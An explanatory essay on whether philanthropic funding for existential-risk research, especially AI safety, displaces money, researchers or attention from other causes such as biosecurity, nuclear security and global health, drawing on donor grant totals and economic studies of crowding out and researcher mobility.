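# Does funding for existential-risk research crowd out attention to other risks?

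## Existential-risk research and who pays for it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Researchers study dangers such as advanced artificial intelligence, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and a small number of very rich donors have paid for much of this work. Critics say this money diverts funds, researchers and public concern from other problems, and biases the field's conclusions. Defenders reply that the donors pay for work nobody else would have funded, and that this makes neglected dangers more visible. Published funding totals differ considerably because their compilers counted different things, so using them to support either side requires care.

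### How the field formed

Scientists had warned since the 1950s that nuclear weapons might end humanity. In a 2002 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom grouped that danger with many others as existential risks and gave the field its standard definition. He called a risk existential if the bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

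In *Democratising Risk*, a critique of their own field, Cremer and Kemp (2021) point out that the second half of Bostrom's definition covers even a humanity that lives sustainably and equitably for a billion years but never makes major technological progress. Many researchers prefer the term "global catastrophic risk", which means a risk of severe global harm, whether or not humanity could recover. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would qualify, though people would very probably rebuild. Donors often use this broader term for their grant programmes, so sums for "existential risk" usually include some work on disasters that humanity would survive.

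In 2005, Bostrom helped found Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which has since closed. The technology investor Jaan Tallinn helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012. In 2000, outside the universities, Eliezer Yudkowsky had set up what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He wanted at first to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. Campos and Schiff recount in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that the institute shifted its focus to the dangers of such AI in 2005.

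Much of the later money came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations and careers to where they do the most good. Its donors look for neglected problems, meaning those that receive few resources relative to their size. Their AI grants have mostly supported the AI safety community, whose members worry mainly about severe and future failures of AI systems. The overlapping AI ethics community is more concerned with harms AI does now, such as discrimination and surveillance. Campos and Schiff warn that these labels misdescribe many individuals, and list concerns the two communities share, including misinformation, lost jobs and independent auditing.

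### The donors up to 2023

The early institutes relied on modest gifts from a few private donors. That changed in 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark had co-founded. Musk also helped launch OpenAI that year, then a charity, which promised to build human-level AI safely. Campos and Schiff put the founding donation at $1 billion, but that was the announced sum. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025), OpenAI received about $137 million in its first four years, roughly a third of it from Musk.

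The largest sustained source of funding was Open Philanthropy, which mainly spends the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Cremer and Kemp added up the grants in its online database on 1 December 2021 and found $196 million for risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $37 million for global catastrophic risks in general. AI accounts for 59 per cent of the combined total. These are cumulative totals for one donor, and Cremer and Kemp note that some of the AI grants had nothing to do with existential risk.

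They also list $14 million from Open Philanthropy to the Oxford institute and $55 million from the same funder to start a Washington centre on security and emerging technology. They list a $25 million AI safety programme at the Future of Life Institute as well, funded partly by the cryptocurrency billionaire Vitalik Buterin, but give no figure for Tallinn. The two Open Philanthropy sums should not be added to the totals by risk, since the same database probably already includes them.

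Campos and Schiff report that Open Philanthropy's grants for AI risk had reached $330 million by 2023. If both counts included the same kinds of grants, Open Philanthropy gave about $134 million in roughly two years, compared with $196 million in all the years before. The total excludes other donors and probably includes a $30 million grant to OpenAI. Some people in the field consider that grant harmful because they think it sped up the technology they feared. So money that a donor classifies as "AI risk" funding may not have paid for what the field's critics or members would call risk research.

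The field came to depend even more on one donor after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had also funded it. *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, a post summarising more than 25 conversations held around February 2024, called funding "even more dramatically concentrated" under Open Philanthropy. In the discussion below it, the post's author guessed that over 60 per cent of the effective altruism movement's catastrophic-risk resources went to AI. Nuclear security received perhaps $30 million from all philanthropists together, though both this figure and the AI share are unaudited impressions.

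### The money in 2026

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its recent sums come from its September 2026 post, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, and are listed below Cremer and Kemp's 2021 count.

| Period | AI | Biosecurity | AI's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All grants to 1 December 2021 | $196m | $99m | 66% |
| 2024 | $168m | $30m | 85% |
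| 2025 | $351m | $65m | 84% |
| 2026 | over $1bn expected for the full year | over $150m by September | periods differ |

The rows are not perfectly comparable. Cremer and Kemp counted everything in the AI category, while the later sums cover technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, which seems to leave out at least some work on AI policy. Still, AI's share has clearly risen since 2021. Biosecurity grants also grew, more than doubling between 2024 and 2025 and more than doubling again by September 2026. Because the whole budget grew so much, biosecurity's smaller share does not in itself mean that AI pushed it aside. Biosecurity might have grown faster still if AI had not been competing for the same donor's money, but a table of grants cannot settle that, because the answer depends on what the donor would otherwise have done.

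Published totals differ even for one donor in one year. Coefficient reports spending $351 million in 2025, while its public grants database shows $324 million for its AI fund. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running list kept by a charitable funding platform, gives $409 million because it adds a second fund that pays for work across catastrophic risks, some of which has no special connection to AI. The database is also incomplete. As of 1 November 2026, it did not show a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, that Coefficient had announced in July.

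The entries on Manifund's list total about $570 million for AI safety in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient's share falls from 72 to 54 per cent. These are the best available figures for philanthropic funding, but they are rough. Some money is counted twice because funders on the list give to each other. Some 2026 entries are targets, such as the $200 million that Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors, listed on a hiring page and has since removed. The entry for Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation, is "up to" $100 million and may include its giving on animal welfare.

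The other funders are also less independent than the fall in Coefficient's share suggests. Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $63 million in its main 2026 round, of which Tallinn supplied $34 million and Moskovitz $29 million. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that 86 per cent of the fund's 2025 money went to AI and 7 per cent to biosecurity. The analysis sorted 89 organisations after a brief look at their websites, a blunt method for groups that work on several risks. Nuclear risk remains a small part of the field. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, an appeal for one of Longview's funds, mentions a $10 million consortium that Longview co-launched in 2025 to revive nuclear philanthropy.

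Coefficient also funds causes that have little to do with extinction. It directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), so AI safety received roughly a third. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a centre that studies philanthropy, that more than $200 million of that year's giving came from donors other than her and Moskovitz. In July 2026 Coefficient gave $1 billion to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, and Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) announced faster spending across its whole global health and wellbeing portfolio. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026) argues that expected wealth from AI companies explains the gift, though Coefficient did not describe it that way.

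That wealth could change the scale of the funding described above. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe has estimated that planned share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI will create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient's chief executive Alexander Berger calculated that if donors spent a tenth of this each year, they would give about $40 billion annually, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. That would still be under a tenth of American giving. Berger said he had "basically no idea" how much of the money Coefficient would handle, since Anthropic's donors are a collection of individuals. Some of them would be funding research on risks from the companies that made them rich. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) remarks that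 the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, are all long-established, and that AI's new prominence has not yet brought in many new ones.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, is the hardest funder to classify. Its stake was worth roughly $130 billion in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). It has committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", but Associated Press (2025) found no timetable for paying it out. The first $40.5 million went to 208 community groups for work such as AI literacy and job training for young people. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* promises another $50 million for similar grants in 2026. None of these community grants is for existential-risk research. Beaty (2026), in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the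 jobs*, reported a far larger pledge in March, intended partly to address job losses that AI may cause. Manifund nonetheless expects the Foundation to give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, extrapolating from a June statement that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. That estimate is one of the least certain parts of the $1.85 billion, because the Foundation had published no list of those grants by November and "resilience" includes AI's effects on young people.

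Manifund mostly excludes government and company money from its total. The British government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million to which Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropies contribute. In the United States, two federal science agencies run AI Forge, which offers universities one-year awards of about $1.5 million for work on controlling and understanding AI systems. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA promised British safety and security researchers computing time worth, by its own estimate, $250 million over five years. None of these sums includes the salaries of safety teams inside AI companies, or public budgets for disease control or nuclear security. The $30 million for nuclear work therefore measures almost only philanthropists' interest.

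A separate group of foundations pays for work on AI's present harms. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that by 2017 the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, based at MIT and Harvard, had raised $26 million from the Omidyar Network, the Knight and Hewlett foundations and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Omidyar has since backed antitrust suits against Google, and its chief executive wants more spent on detecting deepfakes and auditing AI models. The $26 million covers only one initiative in its early years, so comparing it with Open Philanthropy's $330 million would not show how much each group spends overall. Some of the OpenAI Foundation's money also goes to work on present harms. The two groups share some grantees. EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI systems reach decisions, takes money from both Open Philanthropy and Omidyar.

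### Four things a donor might divert

Existential-risk research can be seen as a market in which donors pay for work on topics they choose and researchers decide what to supply, weighing pay, career prospects and curiosity. The market has unusually few buyers. One organisation provides around 70% of the dollars on Manifund's 2025 list, so its staff have a large influence on which questions about AI risk people outside the AI companies can make a living studying.

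If a funder doubles its spending on AI risk, the complaint that this "crowds out" other concerns could refer to money, attention, researchers' time or the conclusions they reach. Evidence of one effect does little to establish the others.

One worry about money may be that other funders see the new grants and give less to AI risk themselves. Economists call this crowding out, and they call it crowding in when one funder's gift encourages others to give. A different worry is displacement across causes, where the donor would otherwise have spent the money on something else, such as malaria. Whether this happens depends entirely on what the donor's next choice would have been.

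Funding for existential-risk research can draw researchers away from other risks even when no other cause loses money. This happens when a specialist in ordinary disease outbreaks takes a grant to study engineered pandemics. It doesn't happen when a programmer leaves an advertising firm to work on AI safety, although the two cases look the same in a grants database.

Journalists, legislators and voters decide which risks get attention, and most of them never receive a grant. A short open letter about extinction can get a week of newspaper coverage at almost no cost, while a large laboratory grant may go unnoticed. Psychologists would need to study whether people who grow more afraid of one danger become less afraid of another, because grant sizes don't show this.

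Funding can also shift a field's conclusions. A researcher may soften a finding because she hopes for another grant. A donor could also change what the field seems to believe by hiring people who already agree with the donor. Through this selection effect, the average opinion among paid researchers would move even if none of them changed their views.

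## When funding one cause reduces funding for others

Suppose a donor gives $10 million to research on risks from AI. Crowding out and crowding in describe how other funders of that research respond to the gift. Displacement is the funding that other causes, such as malaria, lose because of it. The opportunity cost is the good the money would have done in its best alternative use. Every gift has an opportunity cost, but many don't reduce funding for other causes, because the donor might otherwise have kept the money or given it to AI-risk research five years later.

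Critics who say that extinction research takes money from work on poverty or disease are usually claiming displacement, meaning that funding one cause reduces funding for others. Economists have mostly studied crowding out, especially whether people give less to a cause once the government funds it. Their results are easy to misuse in this debate, because a gift that crowds out other AI-risk funders may leave those funders with more to spend on malaria.

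### Crowding out within one cause

The standard theory treats a cause as a public good, meaning that everyone who cares about it benefits from a gift, whoever gives it. Suppose a donor has $90 million and cares how much a research field receives in total, but not who provides it. She counts other people's gifts to the field as part of her own resources and wants half of the combined sum to go to the field. If others give $10 million, the combined sum is $100 million, so she gives $40 million to bring the field's total to $50 million. If others give $20 million, the combined sum is $110 million, so she gives $35 million to bring the total to $55 million. The extra $10 million from others therefore raises the field's total by only $5 million.

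The donor fully offsets the extra money when it comes from taxing her. Suppose the government taxes her $10 million and spends it on the field. She now has $80 million and others give $20 million, so the combined sum is still $100 million. She still wants the field to have $50 million, so she cuts her gift by the full $10 million. Peter Warr proved a result of this kind in the early 1980s, and Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian set out its conditions in 1986. It holds as long as the tax takes no more from each donor than she was already giving. New money from an outside donor is not fully offset, but most of it is if many people are giving. With ten donors like this one, all following the same rule, an extra $10 million from outside raises the field's total by about $0.9 million.

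Real donors rarely behave like this. Around 1990, James Andreoni suggested that this is because people also get satisfaction from their own giving, which he called a "warm glow". A stranger's $10 million is then a poor substitute for a donor's own gift, so she cuts back by less. Someone who cared only about the warm glow would not cut back at all.

Economists measure this response by the crowding-out rate, the amount by which other donors reduce their giving for each extra dollar. At a rate of 0.64, a $10 million gift to AI-risk research leads other donors to withdraw $6.4 million, so the research gains only $3.6 million. The other donors can spend the $6.4 million elsewhere. If the first donor took her $10 million from malaria programmes and the others moved their $6.4 million to them, those programmes would lose only $3.6 million. Critics worried about malaria should therefore hope for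 a high crowding-out rate among AI-risk funders, provided the withdrawn money goes to malaria programmes.

*Government support and charitable donations* (De Wit and Bekkers, 2017), a meta-analysis, found that about two-thirds of earlier estimates pointed to crowding out and a third to crowding in. An extra dollar of government support reduced private donations by 64 cents on average in experiments, but donations rose by 6 cents in non-experimental data. *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?*, a summary for policymakers from IZA World of Labor, reports little evidence of crowding out.

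Both averages are unreliable guides to the effect of a philanthropist's gift. The experimental average comes from participants who can usually see what the "government" has contributed, while most ordinary donors don't know how large a grant their charity gets. The observational average can miss some crowding out because governments and private donors often respond to the same emergency, so their spending rises together. De Wit and Bekkers also found that studies of subsidies to organisations were less likely to find crowding out than studies of direct government spending, contrary to what much of the literature had argued.

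A grant could attract other donations (crowding in) in several ways. It may signal that an organisation is good, an explanation that de Wit (2017), in *Government Expenditures and Philanthropic Donations*, traces to earlier work on nonprofits. A small donor with no time to assess an AI safety group might take a grant from Coefficient Giving as a recommendation. But the same grant could reduce other donations if the group stopped asking anyone else for money. De Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking reviewed four families of theory in *Crowding-out or crowding-in* and concluded that none adequately explains why the measured effects vary so much.

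At first, grants for existential-risk research could barely crowd out other funding for the field because there was so little of it. Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014) counted a few small organisations working on such risks in general, with combined budgets of a few million dollars a year. The two largest, in Oxford and Berkeley, each had about $1.1 million. The review was cursory and based mainly on conversations with two people in the field, but it would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion. A $10 million grant cannot displace $6.4 million of other giving if everyone else gives only $3 million.

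That protection has weakened as the field has grown. On Manifund's rough 2025 list, funders other than Coefficient supplied about $160 million for AI safety, so there is now much more money to crowd out. These funders may also be unusually likely to give less when others give more. Many of them look for neglected causes and try to judge where an extra dollar would do the most good, which makes them closer to Warr's donor than to someone who gives for the warm glow. They can also look up one another's grants, much as participants in an experiment can see what others contribute. The experimental figure may therefore fit them better than it fits the general public, though no study in the meta-analysis looked at a small group of foundations.

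### Evidence that money moves between causes

Tornadoes provide an unusually clean test of whether people have a fixed sum to give to charity. Deryugina and Marx (2020), in *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?*, matched 327 deadly American tornadoes between 2002 and 2017 to tax records from almost 27,000 ZIP codes. They studied people in the same state who lived more than 20 miles from the tornado's path, because they would hear about the disaster without having lost their homes. If donors only moved money from other charities to tornado relief, their total giving would not change.

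Total giving rose by about $2.21 million for each tornado death, though the 95 per cent range runs from just above zero to more than $4 million. Charities within 20 miles of the tornado's path received about $740,000 more per death, and charities in the donors' own areas had no significant loss. An earlier version of the paper by Deryugina and Marx ruled out substitution rates above 16 per cent, but the abstract and conclusion of the later manuscript do not repeat that bound.

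This is good evidence against a completely fixed charity budget, but weaker evidence against partial displacement, because the tax records do not identify which charities people supported. For example, if donors gave $3 million to relief and their total giving rose by $2.2 million, other causes would have lost $800,000. Deryugina and Marx could not test for losses at charities in other states, or for shifts between charities in the donors' own area. Their tax data also cover only people who itemise deductions, who make up about 30 per cent of households but give an estimated 84 per cent of individual donations.

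In *Lift and Shift*, Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm (2017) tracked donations by more than 100,000 people in Britain with dedicated charity accounts, who gave to some 80,000 charities over five years. During that time, a group of thirteen aid charities launched six national appeals for disasters abroad. Over the 20 weeks after an appeal, donations to those thirteen charities were about 70 per cent, and total donations almost 7 per cent, above normal.

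After the disaster appeals, donations to all other charities rose by 10 per cent in the first five weeks, fell below normal in the next five, and were roughly unchanged over the whole period. Data from only the first month would have made it look as if appeals help other charities too. If the appeals had taken all their extra money from other charities, donations to those charities would have fallen by about 4.5 per cent. Scharf and colleagues could reject a fall that large, but the standard error in their appendix is large enough that a loss of 2 or 3 per cent remains possible. Donations to health charities fell by about 5 per cent over the 20 weeks, so an unchanged average can hide a loss for one cause.

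Scharf and colleagues suggest that fears of big campaigns drawing donations away from other charities are exaggerated. The people they cite as having this fear include William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, who wrote about it in 2014. Effective altruists now face much the same complaint about their own spending.

Giving to one charity may also reduce giving outside charity. Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues found, in *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?*, that in the six weeks after foreign disasters, gifts to the American Red Cross rose by 34.9 per cent while political donations fell by 18.8 per cent. These percentages have different bases, so comparing them does not show how much of each extra Red Cross dollar came from politics. Given the British results, some of the missing political donations may also have arrived later.

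Government spending seems to have a different effect. De Wit, Neumayr and colleagues (2018), in *Do Government Expenditures Shift Private Philanthropic Donations to Particular Fields of Welfare?*, found no link between government spending and how much people gave to each field. In a 2017 summary, de Wit reports that higher public spending on health and social protection pushed donors towards the environment, international aid and the arts. He calls this "crosswise crowding-in" but cautions that a sample of 19 countries is not enough to settle the question.

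This evidence all concerns either governments or fairly ordinary givers responding to sudden, visible needs. About half of the British account holders were in the top tenth of British donors, but Scharf and colleagues note that few gave a million pounds or more. Existential-risk research depends on donors who give that much. Aid agencies, which divide large budgets among competing problems, may be a closer comparison.

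When aid for HIV grew rapidly in the 2000s, many people working on other diseases feared it was taking their money. Jeremy Shiffman, a scholar of health policy, compared donors' commitments over time. He concluded that HIV may have caused funding for health systems and population programmes to stagnate, while possibly helping some other health causes, as Lordan, Tang and Carmignani recount in *Has HIV/AIDS displaced other health funding priorities?* He could not determine from trends alone what donors would have done without HIV.

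Lordan and colleagues used aid records for 1991 to 2007 to test whether countries that received more HIV aid received less for other health problems, in the same year or the next. They adjusted for national income, lasting differences between countries and worldwide trends. A 1 per cent rise in HIV aid was associated with a 0.09 per cent fall in aid for the country's general health system. Malaria aid also fell a year later, but their estimate of this effect is implausibly large, so only its direction is informative. They found no fall in tuberculosis aid, perhaps because HIV makes people far more likely to develop tuberculosis and donors treat the two diseases together. When they looked only at countries with little HIV, the displacement effects disappeared.

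Because the regression removes worldwide trends, it can miss a shift that affects every country at once, such as a donor's decision to make malaria a lower priority everywhere. Critics of existential-risk funding are worried about decisions like that. Money is also an imperfect measure of what patients lose. Grépin (2012), in *HIV donor funding has both boosted and curbed the delivery*, examined non-HIV health services in sub-Saharan Africa between 2003 and 2010 and found that HIV funding had strengthened some and weakened others.

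### How one donor divides a budget

Displacement is easiest to see inside a single budget. Coefficient Giving chooses causes by their importance, their neglectedness and how much progress a funder could make, and it tries to divide its money so that the last dollar does about equal good in every area. Under this rule, if the budget is fixed and staff find better grants in AI safety, they should move money there from global health until the last dollar does about equal good in both. They would consider this an improvement, but a critic who doubts their estimates for AI would consider it a loss to people with malaria.

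Critics have a good case that global health is the relevant alternative for Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's fortune. The couple's philanthropy grew out of a partnership with GiveWell, and Coefficient still funds malaria prevention and vaccination. If they had never worried about AI, some of the money would probably have gone to such work. It might also have gone to farm animal welfare, scientific research or housing policy, which Coefficient also supports.

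Coefficient's yearly totals do not show that it cut health funding to pay for AI. It directed just over $650 million in 2024, including $198 million to AI and biosecurity, and over $1 billion in 2025, including $416 million to those two areas. Their share rose from roughly 30 to roughly 40 per cent, but funding for everything else also grew, from about $450 million to about $580 million.

Lordan and colleagues, in their work on HIV, looked for losses in dollars rather than in shares of funding. Measured in dollars, the rest of Coefficient's portfolio did not shrink in 2025.

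This evidence has limits. "Everything else" covers animal welfare, science and some general work on catastrophic risks as well as global health. More than $200 million of the 2025 money came from other donors, so Moskovitz and Tuna's own giving outside AI and biosecurity may have been flat or fallen. A comparison with 2024 also doesn't show what the couple would have given to health in 2025 if they had cared less about AI.

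The 2026 figures raise the same problem on a larger scale. Coefficient expected its AI grants to nearly triple in the same year as its $1 billion gift to GiveWell, so its budget is clearly not fixed from one year to the next.

Over a lifetime, a donor's budget is much closer to fixed. Moskovitz and Tuna have promised to give away most of their wealth. If they keep that promise whatever happens, spending a dollar on AI safety in 2026 means they cannot later give that dollar, or what it would have earned, to something else. The loss to global health might then fall in 2035, and comparing annual grants made today would not reveal it. This seems to me the strongest version of the displacement claim, and it applies equally to spending on every other cause the couple funds.

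### What new donors would otherwise have funded

It is much harder to guess what donors who are new to philanthropy would otherwise have done with their money. An AI company employee might sell shares and give $100 million to AI safety. If she would otherwise have kept it all in the stock market, other causes lose nothing. If she had already pledged the $100 million to charity and was choosing between AI safety and malaria, malaria programs lose the full amount. If she would have kept $70 million invested and given $30 million to hospitals, other causes lose $30 million.

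Displacement is more likely when donors fix their total before picking a cause, whether through an early pledge or a habit of setting aside a certain share of income for charity. Deryugina and Marx note that Americans' donations have stayed at a fairly constant ratio to income, as one would expect if many people budget this way. Their tornado results show that such budgets can grow, at least for a disaster close to home. They cite a review by Laura Gee and Jonathan Meer, who called the evidence on displacement "decidedly mixed".

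New money for AI safety could also help other causes by crowding out older donors. If newly rich AI employees funded the best safety projects, Coefficient might find that its next dollar would do more good in global health and move money there. One commentator interprets the GiveWell gift as a response to expected AI wealth, which would fit this pattern. The effect would be smaller if the new donors preferred projects that Coefficient had never wanted to fund.

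Asking donors what they would otherwise have done with their money is a poor way to find out whether one cause takes funding from another. In one survey that Deryugina and Marx cite, nearly 80 per cent of American households that gave after disasters said this had not affected their other giving. But people may not like to admit that they gave less to a food bank, and donors to AI safety may be reluctant to admit that they gave less to malaria charities for the same reason. Records of what the same people gave before and after they started donating to AI safety would be more convincing, especially if they covered enough years to show whether people had only postponed their other donations.

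## How researchers respond when donors pay for a new topic

When a donor offers $10 million for research on engineered pandemics, some virologists may put aside their work on seasonal flu and apply. A new graduate may join the field instead of working for a drug company. Laboratories that already study engineered pandemics may spend the money outbidding each other for the same few specialists. Other applicants may continue their existing work and describe it in the donor's terms.

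Flu research clearly loses expertise when the virologists leave. The graduate's choice takes attention from other risks only if she would otherwise have worked on one of them. A bidding war brings nobody new into the field, but it can leave a public health agency unable to afford a specialist it wanted to hire. Relabelling doesn't change how much work is done on any topic, though anyone counting grants or papers would see a growing field.

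### Higher pay or more research

If people are the only cost, research spending equals the number of researchers times their average pay. Romer (2001) used this identity to criticise American innovation policy in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*. If a budget grows but the number of researchers cannot, the whole increase goes to higher pay.

The split between higher pay and more research labour depends on the supply elasticity, the percentage rise in labour when pay rises by one per cent. Suppose a field has 100 researchers who earn $100,000 each, and its $10 million budget rises by 30 per cent. If the elasticity is *e* and pay grows by a factor of *w*, labour grows by a factor of *w* to the power *e*. Pay times labour must grow by a factor of 1.3, so *w* to the power (1 + *e*) equals 1.3.

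| Supply elasticity | Average pay | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $130,000 (up 30%) | 100 |
| 0.5 | $119,000 (up 19%) | 109 (up 9%) |
| 2 | $109,000 (up 9%) | 119 (up 19%) |

A donor would prefer the bottom row, but someone worried about other risks might not, because the elasticity doesn't show where the 19 extra researchers came from. It takes years to train a virologist, so higher pay barely increases the total number of virologists in the short run. Higher pay for one topic within virology may still attract many researchers, because virologists can leave other topics. Romer likewise argues that if the total number of scientists is fixed, grants can raise employment at some companies only by lowering it at others.

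The best-known evidence that research money goes into pay is Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), which compared scientists' pay in a large American household survey with changes in federal research spending. That spending rose by 11 per cent as a share of the economy during the defence build-up of 1980 to 1984. Romer reports that, on Goolsbee's estimates, this raised physicists' pay by 6.2 per cent and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5 per cent.

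*Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), a Forbes ASAP column about the study, adds that the data ran from 1968 to 1994 and that pay also rose for mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers. Civil, mining, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, had no such rise. This is evidence against a general boom in engineering, which would probably have raised pay in both groups.

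Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of what research subsidies achieve may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. He also argued that the subsidies directly crowd out private research, because they raise researchers' pay and companies with no federal money have to match it. A university that loses a biosecurity specialist to a well-funded institute is in a similar position.

Goolsbee's figures don't give an elasticity for existential-risk research. Federal spending was only part of the demand for physicists, and he accepted that better pay can bring more people into science in the long run. The price model also fits universities badly. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) points out that prices often don't allocate research inputs and that researchers face large adjustment costs. If a university's pay scale stops it from raising a salary, a new grant may fund a job that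 stays unfilled.

Philanthropists probably have little effect on the general pay of machine-learning engineers, since AI companies hire far more of them. They could have a larger effect on the pay of people who can lead an AI safety team, because such people are scarce and most of the nonprofits that want to hire them rely on the same donors.

### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) examines how much money it takes to get established scientists to change topics. It studies the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research. The NIH lets most scientists propose their own topics, but it also issues calls for work on narrow subjects such as children's brain tumours, usually setting aside $2 million to $3 million for each.

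Myers used software to measure how closely each funding call resembled the past papers of about 140,000 scientists who could have answered it. This produced 20.2 million pairings of a scientist with a call, and the scientist applied in roughly one in 1,800. Scientists were more likely to apply when a call offered more money or was closer to their earlier work. Myers compared these two effects, allowing for how many rivals each scientist could expect, to estimate how much more money a call must offer to make up for an unfamiliar topic.

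Getting a scientist to change topic by one standard deviation of similarity required four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the working-paper abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). That change is smaller than it sounds. In an example from the paper's appendix, a team has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. For them, one standard deviation is about the difference between next testing a dengue vaccine in rhesus monkeys and testing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV.

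Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, an article for a general audience, estimated that changing a scientist's work by 30 per cent would cost about $4 million, more than any common NIH grant provides. At that rate, the $65 million that Coefficient gave to biosecurity in 2025 would change the work of only about 16 scientists by that much. This slightly understates what the donor would get, because the $4 million would pay for research as well as compensate scientists for the trouble of moving.

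These costs make it unlikely that AI safety grants are turning many established malaria researchers into AI researchers. Topics close to the funded one are the most likely to lose staff. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the paper, reports that being in the top percentile of similarity to a call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. A call for work on engineered pandemics will therefore appeal mostly to people who already do very similar work, many of whom study natural outbreaks.

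Neighbouring topics may also lose good researchers. Myers found signs that the targeted calls attracted more productive scientists, which could more than repay the NIH for the extra cost. The change in direction doesn't seem to last. Myers compared winning and losing applicants whose proposals were of equal quality but whose odds differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call, but both differences faded after four to five years. A donor who wants a permanent field may have to keep paying for it, and neighbouring topics may regain some researchers if the donor stops.

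Getting biomedical scientists to change topic is expensive partly because a single piece of their equipment routinely costs over $100,000. Philosophers need little more than some new books, and machine-learning researchers can often keep the same tools. Myers's figures are therefore a better guide to biosecurity than to AI safety, where switching is probably cheaper.

Researchers who do move to a new topic tend to produce less influential work at first. Ryan Hill and colleagues documented this in *The pivot penalty in research* (2025), which covers millions of papers and patents. They measured the size of each paper's pivot by how little the journals it cited overlapped with those cited in the author's recent work. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4 per cent were among the 5 per cent most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2 per cent of those with the largest pivots.

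Researchers might change topic because their old work was going badly, which would make the change look more harmful than it was. Covid-19 provides a partial check, since it gave people in many fields a reason to change topic that had little to do with how their own research was going. Papers about Covid attracted unusual numbers of citations, but researchers whose earlier work was less related still had less impact than those who had already worked on something similar.

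If these results carry over, moving a good influenza researcher to engineered pandemics could set influenza research back more than it advances the new topic, at least for a while. But citations are a poor measure of the benefit. A modest paper on a danger that nobody else studies could be more valuable than a much-cited one in a crowded field, and donors who look for neglected problems are relying on this being true.

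### Where AI safety researchers came from

Romer wanted governments to train more scientists instead of bidding for existing ones, and proposed training grants for universities and better-funded fellowships for graduate students. His evidence also shows that the supply of scientists can depend heavily on who is allowed to respond. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of Americans earning doctorates in science and engineering each year rose from about 8,000 to 10,000, while the number of foreign students earning them at American universities doubled from about 4,500 to 9,000.

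AI safety donors have relied heavily on the same approach. Programmes such as MATS pay newcomers a stipend for a few months and match them with an experienced researcher. This makes the supply of researchers more responsive to funding, because a programmer who wants to change careers can find out whether she is good at the work without first getting a doctorate or going a long time with no income. The people who run the programmes also gain some influence over what the field comes to believe, because they choose whom to admit.

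Most of the field's earliest researchers did not come from work on other risks. Campos and Schiff trace them to online circles of transhumanists, who welcome the prospect of radically enhanced humans, and later to the "rationalist" community around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings. Only a minority of the staff at Yudkowsky's institute and Bostrom's in Oxford had a background in technical AI research. Campos and Schiff report this as a criticism of the two institutes, because it left them prone to ideas that might not fit real AI systems. These origins are also mild evidence against displacement, because the field recruited few people from machine-learning departments or public health schools.

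It is harder to tell whether later recruits were drawn away from work on other risks. A student who joins an effective altruism group because she cares about global poverty may leave it wanting to work on AI. If she would otherwise have become a health economist, global health has lost her. Other recruits are software engineers who might otherwise have built products for an AI company, in which case no other risk has lost a researcher. Looking at people's previous jobs would not distinguish the two cases, because a 22-year-old has rarely worked in the field she would otherwise have chosen.

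### Do grants and papers rise together?

A data set compiled in 2026 lists 323 events in AI safety between 2005 and June 2026, including grants, publications and the founding of organisations. The compiler sorted the events into 18 research topics and used keyword searches of an online archive of scientific papers to estimate how much work each topic attracted. The main finding is that money and research attention are "systematically out of sync". If money pulled researchers from topic to topic, a topic's papers should increase a year or two after its grants, but the pattern in the data appears much less orderly.

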